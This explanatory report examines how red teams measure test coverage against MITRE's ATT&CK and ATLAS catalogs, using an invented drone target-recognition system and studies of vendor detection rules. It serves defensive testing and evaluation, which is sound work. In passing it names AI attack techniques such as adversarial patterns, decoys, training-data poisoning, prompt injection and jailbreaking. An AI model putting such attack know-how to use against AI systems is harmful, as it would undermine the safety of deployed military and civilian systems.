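# Technique coverage as a measure of red-team testing for military AI

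## Attack catalogs, heatmaps and the coverage percentage

A red team is a group of testers who attack a system with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before an enemy does. Many red teams plan their work from a public catalog of attack techniques and then report their coverage, the share of the catalog they tried. The practice comes from network security, where the usual catalog is ATT&CK, a list of behaviour observed in real intrusions. ATT&CK is published by MITRE, an American non-profit company that runs research centres for the federal government. MITRE also publishes ATLAS, a similar catalog for teams that attack AI systems.

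In an invented example, a defence programme office is buying a system that finds and labels vehicles in drone video, and the red team's report states "71% of applicable techniques exercised". The acquisition official can conclude that somebody listed techniques, removed those that seemed not to apply, and tried about seven in ten of the rest at least once. The figure doesn't show whether the system withstood the attacks, because it could be 71% whether they all succeeded or all failed. It also doesn't show how hard the team tried, or whether the missing 29% includes the attack an enemy would choose.

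### How ATT&CK is organised

MITRE made ATT&CK for its own use in a research programme, established in 2010, on a live part of the company's network (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, *MITRE ATT&CK*, 2018). One group imitated known intruders while another hunted for them, and both needed the same vocabulary. MITRE drew up the first version in 2013 and published the catalog in May 2015, with 96 techniques under nine tactics. It has grown a good deal since. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, most entries come from public reports of real incidents, and some come from published research on methods that attackers are likely to take up soon.

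A tactic is the attacker's purpose at one stage of an attack, and the catalog shows it as a column. A technique is a general way of achieving that purpose, shown as one cell in the column. Some techniques divide into sub-techniques. A procedure is a specific instance of a technique or sub-technique, with its tools, commands and settings.

Credential theft shows all the levels. The tactic is Credential Access, in which the attacker wants account names and passwords. One technique under it is OS Credential Dumping, copying login secrets out of the operating system. One of its sub-techniques is LSASS Memory, where the attacker reads the secrets from the memory of the Windows process that checks logins. Strom and colleagues' example of a procedure is APT28, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence, using the PowerShell command language to inject code into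 that process and scrape its memory. This procedure involves three catalog entries (PowerShell, Process Injection and LSASS Memory), so a single action by a red team can fill several cells.

A tester also needs to distinguish implementations, which the matrix does not show. An implementation is a behaviourally distinct way of carrying out a technique, and is more general than a procedure. For example, an intruder can find out how a Windows machine connects to its network by running the ipconfig program or by using PowerShell. Both belong to the technique System Network Configuration Discovery. Strom and colleagues point out that a defender who records only uses of ipconfig may miss the PowerShell route.

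### The same plan applied to AI

MITRE (2023) describes ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) as modelled on ATT&CK and complementary to it, with entries based on both observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by AI red teams and security groups. A technique can therefore appear in the matrix because researchers have shown it to be possible, even if no attack using it has been observed. MITRE has since added a filter that helps users tell emerging techniques from mature ones, and has moved to monthly releases.

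An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. The corresponding technique, MITRE's *Evade AI Model*, includes data crafted to stop a model from identifying what is in front of it, as well as deepfakes that fool a model expecting authentic data. Against the drone system, a red team might paint a pattern on a truck so that the model no longer labels it a vehicle. The procedure would be the specific pattern at a given size, seen from a given height by a particular version of the model. The attack also depends heavily on what the attacker knows. Law, in a University of South Australia glossary, describes an attacker who has access to the device that holds the model, reverse-engineers the model and then optimises the hostile input against it. On a heatmap, a team that does all this may colour in the same single cell as a team that puts tape on a truck and flies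 past once.

A poisoning attack changes training data or a model to plant an error or a hidden trigger. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* covers changes to the data or their labels, and notes that the planted weakness becomes active later, when the attacker supplies an input containing the trigger. This is hard to test because the planting and triggering may happen months apart and in different organisations. A sub-technique in the catalog, *Poison AI Model*, covers tampering with the model's internal numerical settings, but its definition also includes training on poisoned data, so one poisoning experiment could reasonably count under both entries.

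### From a defender's map to a tester's score

A heatmap is the catalog drawn as a grid whose cells are coloured by coverage or score. It began as a record of what defenders could see. In the exercises that gave rise to ATT&CK, the main measure of success was how well defenders detected documented adversary behaviour. People coloured the matrix in spreadsheets until MITRE released the *ATT&CK Navigator*, a tool in which users can colour cells, add comments and assign numbers. Its documentation lists defensive coverage and planning by red and blue teams among its uses (a blue team is the defending side).

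By 2019 MITRE had a routine for drawing such a map for a security operations centre, the staff who watch an organisation's network. *Lessons Learned Applying ATT&CK-Based SOC Assessments* (SANS, 2019), the description of a conference talk, presents it as a light process that relies on interviews and documents alone, without attacking the network. The handbook *Getting Started with ATT&CK* (Strom, Schulz and Nickels, 2019) has a chapter by Andy Applebaum of MITRE that sets out the steps. For each technique, the assessor judges whether existing detection rules would probably catch it and, if not, whether the right data are at least being collected. A more advanced team grades its confidence as low, some or high, draws a separate map for each tool, and combines the maps by keeping the highest score in each cell. A cell can therefore turn green because one tool detects the technique, even if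 the others miss it.

Applebaum knew the result was rough and told readers not to worry about pinpoint accuracy. For anyone who wanted greater accuracy, he recommended adversary emulation, a red-team exercise that mimics a known threat. The exercise would check the map's estimates.

Red teams began using the map for their own work at about the same time. In a conference talk recorded in MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 2018* (2018), two Deloitte consultants explained how they chose techniques for attackers and defenders to work through together. The 2019 handbook encourages red teams to map their operations to ATT&CK and to include a Navigator image in their reports. Its worked example lays the techniques available in Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack tool, over those that researchers had attributed to OilRig, an Iranian group. Techniques common to both appear in purple, and the red team starts with those.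 Strom and colleagues recommend the mapping because red teams tend to rely on methods that have always worked for them, and often do not know how far those overlap with the methods of the enemy they are supposed to represent. They present the map as a way to choose relevant attacks, and their chapter sets no percentage of techniques for a team to cover.

The percentage had a commercial use. MITRE's 2018 paper suggested that buyers could compare security products by coverage before buying them. *How do Endpoint Detection Products Make Use of MITRE ATT&CK?*, by Virkud, Inam and colleagues, cites a 2020 survey which found that 57% of responding security professionals used ATT&CK to judge the products they had deployed. The creator of MITRE's product evaluations, who has since moved to a vendor, writes in Security Boulevard's *Turning Up the Heat on ATT&CK Heatmaps to Address Residual Risk* (2025)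 that almost all products in two large classes of security software now include a heatmap.

Testers who had coloured in an ATT&CK grid could easily do the same for AI with ATLAS, which came with the same layout and some of the same tools. In 2023, MITRE listed internal red teaming among the uses of ATLAS. Its staff had also released add-ons that let CALDERA, MITRE's program for automating network attacks, carry out ATLAS techniques.

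### MITRE's early warnings

MITRE cautioned users from early on. Applebaum's advice was about workload: he told small teams not to start with a full heatmap because they would probably burn out. Splunk, which makes software for searching security logs, reproduces a MITRE licence with a 2018 copyright line. In it, MITRE says it does not claim that ATT&CK lists every possible behaviour, and that covering whole categories of techniques will not guarantee full defensive coverage.

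Nickels and Kovar (2019), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, described an imaginary company whose analysts identify an Iranian group as the main threat. Its defenders write detections for that group's techniques, its red team tests them, and the detections work, but an intruder still gets in. The speakers blamed this partly on a red team that had not tested in depth or worked with the defenders, and on executives with a false sense of security. They also warned that one detection signature does not completely cover a technique.

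In March 2020, Strom and colleagues revised MITRE's 2018 design paper and added a section on coverage, written for red teamers and managers who buy tools as well as defenders. They call it unrealistic to cover every technique, or even every procedure within a single technique, since nobody can know all the procedures in advance. Anyone who claims coverage should be able to explain which procedures the claim includes. They close by saying that "we cannot consider filling out a checklist as 'done'".

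These warnings do not rule out counting, but they leave each organisation to decide what "covered" means. The matter is still open. In *Beyond the Heatmap*, written for MITRE in September, Feffer (2026) asks again whether a rule labelled with a technique can reliably detect that technique.

### Detection coverage and exercised coverage

Coverage can mean two things. Detection coverage is the share of a stated list of techniques for which a defender claims to have a working detection. Virkud (2024) explains that a vendor's "90% coverage" may mean only that there is at least one detection rule for 90% of the techniques. Exercised coverage is the share of a stated list of techniques that a red team tried at least once. The 71% in the drone report is exercised coverage.

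Exercised coverage is easier to verify than a heatmap built from interviews, because an attempt leaves logs that a reader can check, while the heatmap may record only what the staff believe. But a detection claim, if true, shows that the defence works in some respect. An exercised technique shows only what the testers did, so the report has to give the outcome separately. This limitation matters more under the definition of red teaming by Strom and colleagues, in which the team aims to reach the operation's end objective undetected and so show the effect on the mission. A team could reach that objective with three techniques, or try 71% of a list without reaching it.

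Most published criticism concerns detection coverage, so each argument needs checking before it is applied to a red team's figure. The argument about variants applies directly. *The MITRE ATT&CK Framework Is Not A Bingo Card*, a post from the research firm Forrester, argues that detecting one instance of a technique does not show that its other variations would be detected. It cites Process Injection, the running of hostile code inside another program. MITRE's *Analytic Coverage Comparison* (2024), a count across four public collections of detection rules, supports this. It attributes 62 rules to Process Injection in general, yet eight of the twelve sub-techniques it lists have no rule of their own. The same objection applies to red-team trials, where a trial is one attempt at one technique under recorded conditions. A red team that injects code by one method has filled the Process Injection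 cell without trying the other methods. MITRE's point that nobody can complete the catalog also applies.

Sequences of techniques matter to red teams and defenders for different reasons. The Forrester post argues that a single technique is rarely malicious in itself, so a defender has to recognise the sequence to tell an intruder from a system administrator. A red team already knows that its own actions are hostile, but if it tries techniques one at a time, it misses attack chains, in which earlier steps make later ones possible. For example, a stolen password may give an attacker access to the training data, which the attacker can then poison.

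False alarms are a problem for defenders that has no close counterpart in red teaming. Staff run ipconfig all day for legitimate reasons, so an alert on each use would overwhelm the analysts. Running the same command takes a red team little effort, yet it can add as much to the coverage percentage as a difficult technique. Defenders also face techniques that their software has no workable way to detect. Red teams may lack the permission, access or time to try some techniques, and limiting the list to "applicable" techniques can remove these without readers noticing.

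Both figures become less reliable as they age. Applebaum observed that changes in a network can weaken defences that once passed a test. The change can be more abrupt with AI, because retraining produces a model that the red team has never attacked.

### Some terms from defence testing

Military buyers distinguish developmental from operational testing. Developmental tests, run while engineers are still designing and building the system, show whether it meets its specification and what needs repair. In operational tests, ordinary military users use a nearly finished system under realistic conditions so that evaluators can judge whether it is effective and suitable for its mission. A heatmap cell looks the same whether it was filled in a laboratory during development or in a field exercise.

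Contractor testers work for the company that builds the system, so they can usually access the training data and the model, but their employer has an interest in the result. Government testers are more independent but may arrive after the model has been trained, when the contractor holds the data. This division affects poisoning tests most, because the testers best placed to attempt poisoning are often not the ones whose findings count.

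Testers sometimes fill such gaps with a white card, a test controller's declaration that an event has happened, made instead of carrying it out. The controller might declare that an intruder has altered the training images, and the team then examines what follows. This can be sensible when the real act would be dangerous or too slow, but it does not show that an enemy could have altered the images. Counting white-carded techniques as exercised therefore overstates what the team did.

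The documents that trace the heatmap's history describe corporate security teams and commercial products, so they do not show how common such percentages are in defence programmes or how often an acquisition official sees a line like the one in the drone report. A vendor's account of heatmaps in security software is evidence only about that market. MITRE mentions a NATO exploratory team on threats to AI systems and their assurance, begun in March 2023, but gives no coverage figures from it.

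## Calculating a coverage figure for a campaign

To calculate exercised coverage, a team divides the number of listed techniques it exercised by the number on the list:

coverage = |E ∩ L| ÷ |L|

L is the list, E is the set of techniques the team exercised, and the vertical bars stand for the number of items in a set. Techniques outside the list and repeat attempts add nothing to the result. *The Procedural Semantics Gap in Structured CTI* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to records of real intrusions, defining coverage as the fraction of ATT&CK techniques and sub-techniques that appear at least once in the recorded campaigns.

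The division is easy, but somebody has to decide what belongs in E and L, and those decisions can change the answer a great deal. Take the drone report's 71%. Suppose the red team exercised 20 techniques against the aerial target-recognition system. It ran eight of them on the fielded configuration, meaning the model, camera and computer that military users will operate. It ran the other twelve only on a surrogate, a stand-in model that the team could attack freely. It judged 28 techniques applicable to the system. The same logs then support all of these figures:

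| Numerator | Denominator | Sum | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exercised techniques | ATLAS, September 2025 edition | 20 ÷ 66 | 30% |
| All exercised techniques | ATLAS, November 2025 edition | 20 ÷ 84 | 24% |
| All exercised techniques | ATLAS, May 2026 edition | 20 ÷ about 101 | about 20% |
| All exercised techniques | Techniques judged applicable | 20 ÷ 28 | 71% |
| Exercised on the fielded configuration | Techniques judged applicable | 8 ÷ 28 | 29% |

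### The edition of the catalog

ATLAS had 30 techniques and 17 sub-techniques when MITRE (2021) launched its website. By the September 2025 data release, it had 66 and 46, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists 84 and 56 for version 5.1.0, released that November. Vectra AI is a security vendor, but it takes the counts from MITRE's changelog, and the 18 techniques it says the release added account for the rise from 66 to 84. *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the training company CyberDefenders, lists roughly 101 techniques, or 170 entries with sub-techniques, for the release of 27 May 2026. If all 20 of the drone team's techniques appear in every edition, its coverage therefore falls from 30% to 20% in eight months with no change in its testing.

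The denominator also changes more often now. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases. ATT&CK gets a new major version twice a year, and its number of techniques for business networks rose about 2%, from 222 to 227, between the April and October 2026 versions. If a red team plans a six-month campaign from ATLAS, six new releases could come out before it finishes.

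Much of the growth has little to do with recognising vehicles from the air. Cunningham and Dotter describe adding more entries on language models and on agents, which are AI systems that take actions with limited human oversight. Their project with industry helped to develop more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. In RAG Credential Harvesting, added in September 2025, an attacker gets a language model to find passwords in the documents it can search. The drone system has no language model, but each such entry still lowers its coverage of the whole catalog. The growth can also hide progress. If the team exercised four more techniques by May 2026, it would have 24 out of about 101 and would report 24%, the same figure as in November.

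The number of tactics also changes. In April 2026, MITRE split the ATT&CK tactic Defense Evasion in two, which brought the total to 15 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). A team that had tried at least one technique under each of the 14 old tactics, but only one under Defense Evasion, might now have covered only 14 of 15.

A team that counts ATT&CK techniques automatically can understate its coverage by including old entries, which MITRE keeps in its data files for reference. The autumn instalment of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) distinguishes revoked entries, which another entry has replaced, from deprecated ones, which have no replacement. *AutoSUT* (2026) counted 835 technique entries in the raw file for version 18.1 of ATT&CK for business networks, and 691 after removing the revoked and deprecated ones. A team that had exercised 200 of those 691 would report 24% coverage using the raw count and 29%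 using the cleaned one.

CyberDefenders advises readers to cite a release version instead of a fixed number of techniques. A month and year may not be enough to identify the version. ZIRAN's *MITRE ATLAS Mapping*, the documentation of an automated red-teaming tool, describes an October 2025 release with 16 tactics and 86 techniques, while Vectra AI gives 15 tactics and 66 techniques for the same month. The main data file in MITRE's *ATLAS Data* includes a version number that a team can copy into its report. It makes sense to choose the version when planning starts, calculate the percentage from that version throughout, and list separately any relevant techniques that MITRE adds before the report is due.

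### Techniques or sub-techniques

A team can count techniques alone, crediting the parent technique when any of its sub-techniques is tried, or it can count each technique and sub-technique as a separate entry. Counting techniques alone usually gives the higher figure. For example, *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), a dataset drawn from reports on real attacks, includes 123 ATT&CK techniques and 146 sub-techniques across all 15 tactics. The April 2026 version of ATT&CK has 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques, so the dataset covers 100% of tactics, 55% of techniques and 39% of techniques and sub-techniques combined.

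The worst mistake is to include sub-techniques in the numerator or the denominator but not both, which is easy to do because writers call sub-techniques "techniques" too. EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), an introduction from a body that certifies security professionals, says that ATLAS has 170 techniques, but CyberDefenders gives 170 as the total including sub-techniques. Dividing the drone team's 20 techniques by 170 would give 12%, a meaningless figure because the 20 excludes any sub-techniques the team tried.

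For the drone system, counting only techniques and not sub-techniques can hide a central threat. MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat information, keeps a copy of the ATLAS entries that includes a sub-technique on physical countermeasures. It covers patterns printed on stickers or clothing, disguises, decoys, and laser pointers and other tools for disrupting a sensor. These are obvious ways to fool a camera in the air. But the sub-technique has the same parent as one about acquiring internet domains, so a team that counts only parents gets the same credit for registering a domain as for building a decoy truck. If the count stops at techniques, the report should name the sub-techniques behind each filled cell.

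### Techniques that apply to the system

Dividing by the whole catalog penalises a team for leaving out attacks that don't apply to the system it is testing. EC-Council recommends filtering the matrix for each system, since a chatbot that searches documents faces different threats from a computer vision system. In the example, filtering cuts the list from 84 techniques to 28, which raises coverage from 24% to 71%. The choice of which techniques to include affects the figure more than any other choice and depends most on the team's own judgement.

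The 56 excluded techniques might fall into four groups. Thirty-one need a language model or an agent, and the system has neither. Nine depend on a public app or web service, which it also lacks. Ten are ordinary network intrusions that the programme office has assigned to a separate cyber test. The last six require access to the training data, which the contractor refused to give.

Few readers would dispute the first 40 exclusions. The ten network techniques apply to the system, and leaving them out is fair only if the other test takes place and its report covers them. The six techniques that involve training data also apply, and may be among the most serious because a poisoning attack would use them. The team left them out because it couldn't try them. Restoring those six makes coverage 20 out of 34, or 59%. Also restoring the network techniques makes it 20 out of 44, or 45%.

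*Synthetic APTs* (2026), a study in which AI agents imitated known hacking groups on a practice network, is a good model for stating exclusions. It leaves out techniques specific to mobile devices, industrial control systems, cloud services and macOS, and explains that the practice network had none of these. That is reasonable for research into how faithfully the agents imitated each group, but an acquisition report has to base its list of techniques on the system the military will use, not on the test range. If the real drone sends its video through a cloud service and the test range has no such service, the list should include attacks on that service and mark them as untested.

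Exclusions can also be partial, and a yes-or-no entry for each tactic would hide this. ZIRAN's documentation lists limited coverage of two ATLAS tactics. One is AI Model Access, where coverage is limited because the tool sends its attacks through the model's normal query interface and does not try to gain access as an intruder would.

Teams can also shorten the list with the technique maturity filter, which uses a field that MITRE added to the ATLAS data in September 2025. The field has three levels. "Feasible" means a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" means it has been effective in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system. "Realized" means a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

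Starting with realized techniques is sensible for a company with a small security staff but riskier for a weapons programme. A foreign military has good reason to keep a working attack on target recognition secret until it needs it, so the absence of a public incident is weak evidence that the attack doesn't exist. Counting only realized techniques also makes high scores easy to obtain. If seven of the drone system's 28 techniques are at the realized level and the team has tried all seven, it can report 100% coverage. The filtered list may also change even when MITRE adds no techniques, because a new incident can move an existing technique up a level. Showing the maturity level in an extra column of the results is more useful than excluding techniques because of it.

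### What counts as exercised

The drop from 71% to 29% in the example comes entirely from the counting rule. A team may use a surrogate because the real model is classified, unfinished or needed elsewhere, or because an attack that requires thousands of attempts is impractical on an aircraft. But an attack that succeeds or fails against the surrogate may do the opposite against the real model, camera and software. The programme office can use the twelve surrogate results to choose which attacks to try next, but they need a separate count because they don't show how the fielded system responds.

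The rule also has to define an attempt. If the team paints a truck with a hostile pattern but bad weather grounds the drone, the team has prepared the attack, but the pattern never reached the model. A workable rule would require a log showing that the hostile input reached a working model. It should also exclude white-carded steps, or at least count them separately, and specify whether one trial is enough.

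It is harder to decide whether one test should count towards several techniques. In one example from its documentation, ZIRAN credits a test called Basic Instruction Override to four ATLAS entries: prompt injection (feeding hostile instructions to a language model), its direct form, jailbreaking and prompt crafting. The documentation describes multiple credit as normal, and it may accurately reflect what the test does. But it has a large effect on the percentage. Three of the four entries are techniques, so seven tests credited this generously could fill 21 cells. Readers can see this if a report gives the number of separate tests next to the number of techniques.

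In strict mode, one of the same tool's automatic checks fails if the attack library represents fewer than 60 ATLAS techniques. This check examines the library's contents before the tool is used on a target. A team that copied the number into a campaign report might therefore be counting tests it never ran.

Pooling results has a similar effect. *Synthetic APTs* marks a technique as observed if it appeared in any experiment with a given hacking group, across two scenarios and two models playing the defender. This works for a catalog of behaviour, but in an acquisition campaign it could combine an attack on last year's model with one on this year's, producing a map that matches no actual version. Detection coverage is just as sensitive to counting rules, and excluding weaker detections can halve it.

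A campaign that uses both ATT&CK and ATLAS also has to account for overlap between them. A team might combine the two catalogs because an attacker may well break into a network before reaching the model. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026), which examines attacks on hospitals, found 33 ATT&CK techniques for which ATLAS publishes a cross-reference. Unless the team merges such pairs, its list would contain the same technique twice, and one phishing email could fill two cells. The study could match the remaining techniques only at the level of tactics, and it labels those matches as its own inferences.

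### Weights

The plain formula counts all techniques equally. A weighted version gives each technique a weight, adds up the weights of the exercised techniques, and divides by the total weight of the list. Suppose the programme office gives a weight of 3 to the five techniques it fears most and a weight of 1 to the other 23, for a total of 38. If the team's 20 techniques include all five, weighted coverage is 30 out of 38, or 79%. If they include only one of the five, it is 22 out of 38, or 58%. Plain coverage is 20 out of 28, or 71%, in both cases.

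The weights can come from a tiered ranking such as the one in *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats*, which covers 333 ATT&CK techniques. The top tier includes any technique used by at least ten of the threat entities in the paper's data. It also includes techniques used by six or more if ATT&CK lists at most two kinds of data that could reveal them, and techniques linked to certain software flaws that ransomware gangs exploit. These rules usefully favour attacks that are both common and hard to detect, but the cutoffs are abrupt. For example, a technique with nine users and three kinds of data goes into the second tier unless it has a ransomware link.

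Some evidence suggests that weighting can affect rankings less than one might expect. *An investigation of security controls and MITRE ATT&CK techniques* (2022) proposed seven measures for ranking defensive controls, some of which account for how adversaries use techniques or how severe the techniques are. Five of the other six measures put the same eight controls at the top as plain technique coverage did, and the study calls plain coverage the most important of the seven. But the percentages can change even when the ranking doesn't, and a programme office usually has only one campaign to judge and nothing to rank it against. In the example, the weighted figure varies by 21 points depending on which techniques the team skipped.

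Weights are also harder to justify for AI than for networks. CyberDefenders counts 57 case studies for the roughly 101 techniques in the May 2026 release of ATLAS. Some of the case studies are demonstrations, so how often a technique appears depends partly on what researchers chose to try. A programme office that wants weights would do better to base them on the harm each attack could do to the mission, set them before testing starts, and publish the unweighted figure too.

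### Gray Swan's coverage map

Gray Swan, a company that sells protection and red-teaming for AI systems, made several of these choices in its *MITRE ATLAS Coverage Map*, dated 13 February 2026. The map covers three products, Shade, Cygnal and Arena. Its headline figures are direct coverage of 93% of tactics (13 of 14) and 83% of "key techniques", and coverage of 6 of the 14 additions (43%) that ATLAS made for AI agents in October 2025.

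All three figures can be true of one product line because they have different denominators. Each tactic is a whole column of the matrix, and the headline doesn't specify how much of a column must be covered for the tactic to count. If one technique is enough, 13 techniques could cover 13 tactics, but that is only about 20% of the 66 techniques on the map's label. "Key techniques" seems to mean a selection, but the headline doesn't include how many there are or how they were chosen. The agent additions are a short list of recent entries, for which a vendor has had the least time to build anything. A buyer with a chatbot that uses no tools might reasonably care most about the 83%, while a buyer of AI agents should look at the 43%.

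The list of agent additions also seems to mix techniques with sub-techniques. MITRE's update lists 15 new entries, seven of them techniques and eight sub-techniques. If Gray Swan took its 14 from that list, at least seven are sub-techniques, whereas the 66 on the label includes only techniques.

The map is labeled "v4.1", with 14 tactics, 66 techniques and the date October 2025. MITRE's data release with 66 techniques was version 5.0.0, which had 15 tactics. Version 5.1.0, with 16 tactics and 84 techniques, had been out for about three months when the map appeared. Covering 13 of those 16 tactics would be 81% coverage, unless the products also covered a tactic missing from the map.

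Unlike many heatmaps, the map defines its colours. "Direct" means automated and ready for production, "partial" means detection or services, and "out of scope" means traditional security and infrastructure. These are claims about what the products can do, so the map is not evidence that anyone has used the techniques against a particular customer's system. A defence contractor that bought the products could not reuse the 93% figure in its own test report.

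### Coverage is not the share of attacks prevented

The most common misreading of a coverage figure treats the share of techniques covered as the chance of being safe. *Technique mitigation coverage definitions* (2026), a documentation page from ServiceNow, which sells workflow software to large organisations, divides coverage into percentage bands: none at 0, poor from 1 to 20, fair from 21 to 40, good from 41 to 60, very good from 61 to 80, and excellent from 81 to 100. The description of each band then treats the percentage as a success rate. With "very good" coverage, according to the page, an organisation's controls can prevent an attack in 61 to 80 percent of scenarios.

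A coverage figure equals the share of attacks prevented only in the unusual case where each scenario depends on a single technique, all techniques are equally common, and each control stops every attack it nominally covers. Suppose an organisation has controls for eight of ten techniques, which puts it at the top of the "very good" band. If 70 of the next 100 attacks use the other two techniques, the controls can prevent 30 at most. If the controls also miss half of the attacks they are meant to stop, they prevent 15.

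ServiceNow's descriptions also state that the chance of an attack falls as coverage rises. Controls may make an attack less likely to succeed, but how often attackers try depends largely on what they want. For example, a drone that watches an enemy's vehicles will attract attacks however high its technique coverage is.

The mistake is worse with a red team's figure, which doesn't describe defences as ServiceNow's bands do. On ServiceNow's scale, the drone report's 71% would count as "very good" and suggest protection in roughly seven out of ten scenarios, even if every attack had succeeded.

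### What has to accompany the percentage

A reader can check a coverage percentage only if the report also gives the catalog version, the list of techniques, the exclusions with a reason for each, and the counting rule. Published work often supplies some of these. For example, *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) states that its searches for signs of attack cover 16 of about 200 ATT&CK techniques. It attributes the limit to having only network recordings and Windows event logs, and names other data sources that would add techniques. This is much more informative than "8%" alone, but because the total is rounded, readers still have to guess the catalog version.

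For the drone system, the minimum fits in a short paragraph:

> The team exercised 20 of 28 applicable techniques (71%) from ATLAS data version 5.1.0, not counting sub-techniques. A technique counts if a log shows at least one attempt that reached a working model. Eight of the 20 meet this rule on the fielded configuration and the other 12 only on a surrogate. The team excluded 56 techniques: 31 need a language model or agent, 9 need a public service that the system lacks, 10 belong to the separate cyber test, and 6 need training data that the contractor withheld. The annex lists all 84 techniques with their status.

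An acquisition official who thinks the contractor should have given access to its training data can put those six techniques back on the list, which gives a coverage figure of 59%. An official who cares only about the system that troops will use can count only the eight, which gives 29%, or 24% if the six are also put back on the list.

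## Evidence on what coverage figures measure

No published study seems to have tested whether a red team's coverage predicts how well a system resists later attacks. The closest evidence comes from network defence, where researchers have examined what products' coverage claims are based on, and from software testing, where they have compared coverage with the faults that tests find.

### Coverage in three commercial rule sets

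In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) studied October 2022 snapshots of the detection rules in Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, three products that watch individual computers for signs of attack. The vendors' analysts label each rule with the techniques it is meant to detect. The researchers counted a technique as covered if at least one rule had its label, then divided the number of covered techniques by the 191 in version 11 of ATT&CK, leaving out sub-techniques.

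| | Carbon Black | Splunk | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled rules | 867 | 911 | 473 |
| Techniques covered | 105 (55%) | 100 (52%) | 92 (48%) |
| Counting only high-risk rules | no score | 25% | 26% |
| Counting only high-severity rules | 46% | no score | 26% |
| Counting only high-confidence rules | no score | 46% | no score |

Severity is the damage an attack could do, confidence is the likelihood that an alert is genuine, and risk combines the two. Analysts are likely to look at low-risk alerts last, so a technique that only low-risk rules detect may count as covered but be ignored in practice. When Virkud and colleagues counted only high-risk rules, coverage fell by about half for both products that publish a risk score. The size of the drop depends on which score is used. Carbon Black's coverage fell by only nine points when they filtered by severity, and Splunk's fell by six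 when they filtered by confidence. The scores are also developers' judgements, so they may not be consistent across vendors.

Coverage of tactics hardly changed. With only high-risk rules, Splunk still covered 13 of the 14 tactics and Elastic covered 12. A figure like Gray Swan's 93% of tactics could therefore stay the same even if coverage of techniques fell by half.

The researchers analysed a fourth rule set, Sigma, separately. Sigma is a public collection written by hundreds of contributors, and its quality control may be less uniform. It had the highest coverage of the four, at 79%, but this also fell when the researchers removed the less critical rules.

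All these percentages describe the rules' labels. The researchers read the rules but didn't run attacks against them, so the study doesn't show how often a labelled rule fires when someone uses the technique.

### The techniques that no product covered

Of the 191 techniques, 53 (28%) had no rule in any of the three commercial products, so a customer who bought all three would have covered 72% of the techniques. To find out why, three researchers independently read MITRE's descriptions of the 53 techniques, noted likely reasons, and discussed each technique until they agreed. They gave some techniques more than one reason.

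The most common reason, for 21 techniques, was that no effective way of detecting them was known. MITRE itself warns of this problem for 14 of them. One is Execution Guardrails, in which hostile software checks that it has reached the intended victim before doing anything. Such checks resemble ordinary requests for system information, so a rule to detect them would produce many false alarms. Another 13 techniques target equipment that these products don't monitor, such as cloud servers. Nine depend on which applications a customer runs, nine have detection advice too vague to turn into a rule, and eight take place on other people's systems, such as when an attacker studies a company's staff on social media. A few involve hardware, removable drives, human behaviour or links between separate events. The researchers found no reason for two.

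They concluded that a product could reach full coverage only by adding poor rules. This finding doesn't apply to red teams, because a technique that is hard to detect may be easy to try. For example, a red team can read a contractor's social media pages in an afternoon, and no product on the contractor's computers will detect it.

The three vendors also concentrated on similar techniques. Virkud and colleagues ranked the techniques by the share of each product's rules devoted to them and compared the rankings using Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The coefficient was 0.63 for Carbon Black and Splunk, 0.64 for Splunk and Elastic, and 0.74 for Carbon Black and Elastic. These figures don't show whether the vendors agreed about which attacks matter most or all wrote rules where rules are easiest to write. In either case, a second product is likely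 to be strong in many of the same places as the first.

### Different labels for the same behaviour

To see whether vendors label consistently, the researchers looked for rules that name the same threat, such as a particular hacking group, piece of malware or software flaw. They found 37 threats named in the rules of at least two products. For 19 of these, no two products shared a technique label, and the labels matched completely for only one threat. Across all 37 threats, 37 of 296 labels (12.5%) matched.

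These counts probably overstate the disagreement. A hacking group does many things, so two vendors can write rules about the same group that look for different actions and correctly give them different labels. The case studies are stronger evidence because they compare rules for the same action. In one, attackers take over another account's privileges using a command that sends text to a named pipe, a channel through which Windows programs exchange data. The command would set off a rule in all three products. Carbon Black and Elastic label their rules Access Token Manipulation, while Splunk labels its rule both Command and Scripting Interpreter and Create or Modify System Process. Virkud and colleagues regard all three labels as sensible.

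Products that detect the same thing can have different coverage percentages. Suppose that the list contains ten techniques, and that one product has only Elastic's rule and another has only Splunk's. Both rules detect the same command, but Elastic's is labelled with one technique and Splunk's with two others, so the first product covers 10% of the list and the second 20%. A customer who buys both can claim 30% coverage, although the second product adds no protection.

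MITRE staff who discussed the results with the researchers were less worried, and one argued that varied labelling could even be good. The researchers agree that the variation does little harm when experienced analysts use the labels to explain an alert, but they object to counting the labels and treating the total as a measure of security. That objection also applies to red teams, which label their own actions from the same kind of catalog, so two teams could carry out identical attacks on the drone system and report different coverage.

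### What MITRE's evaluations measured

MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations provide evidence from attacks that testers carried out. Since 2018, MITRE has imitated known hacking groups on a practice network where vendors have installed their products. Trifiletti describes in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* how MITRE's staff study a group's methods, rebuild them as a complete intrusion, and work out what a defender should detect. They then record each product's response to each small step.

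Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, reanalysed the first four rounds, from 2018 to 2022, which had 37 participants in total and about 16,400 recorded detections. They separated two measures:

visibility = substeps the product recorded ÷ all substeps

analytic coverage = substeps the product flagged as malicious ÷ substeps it recorded

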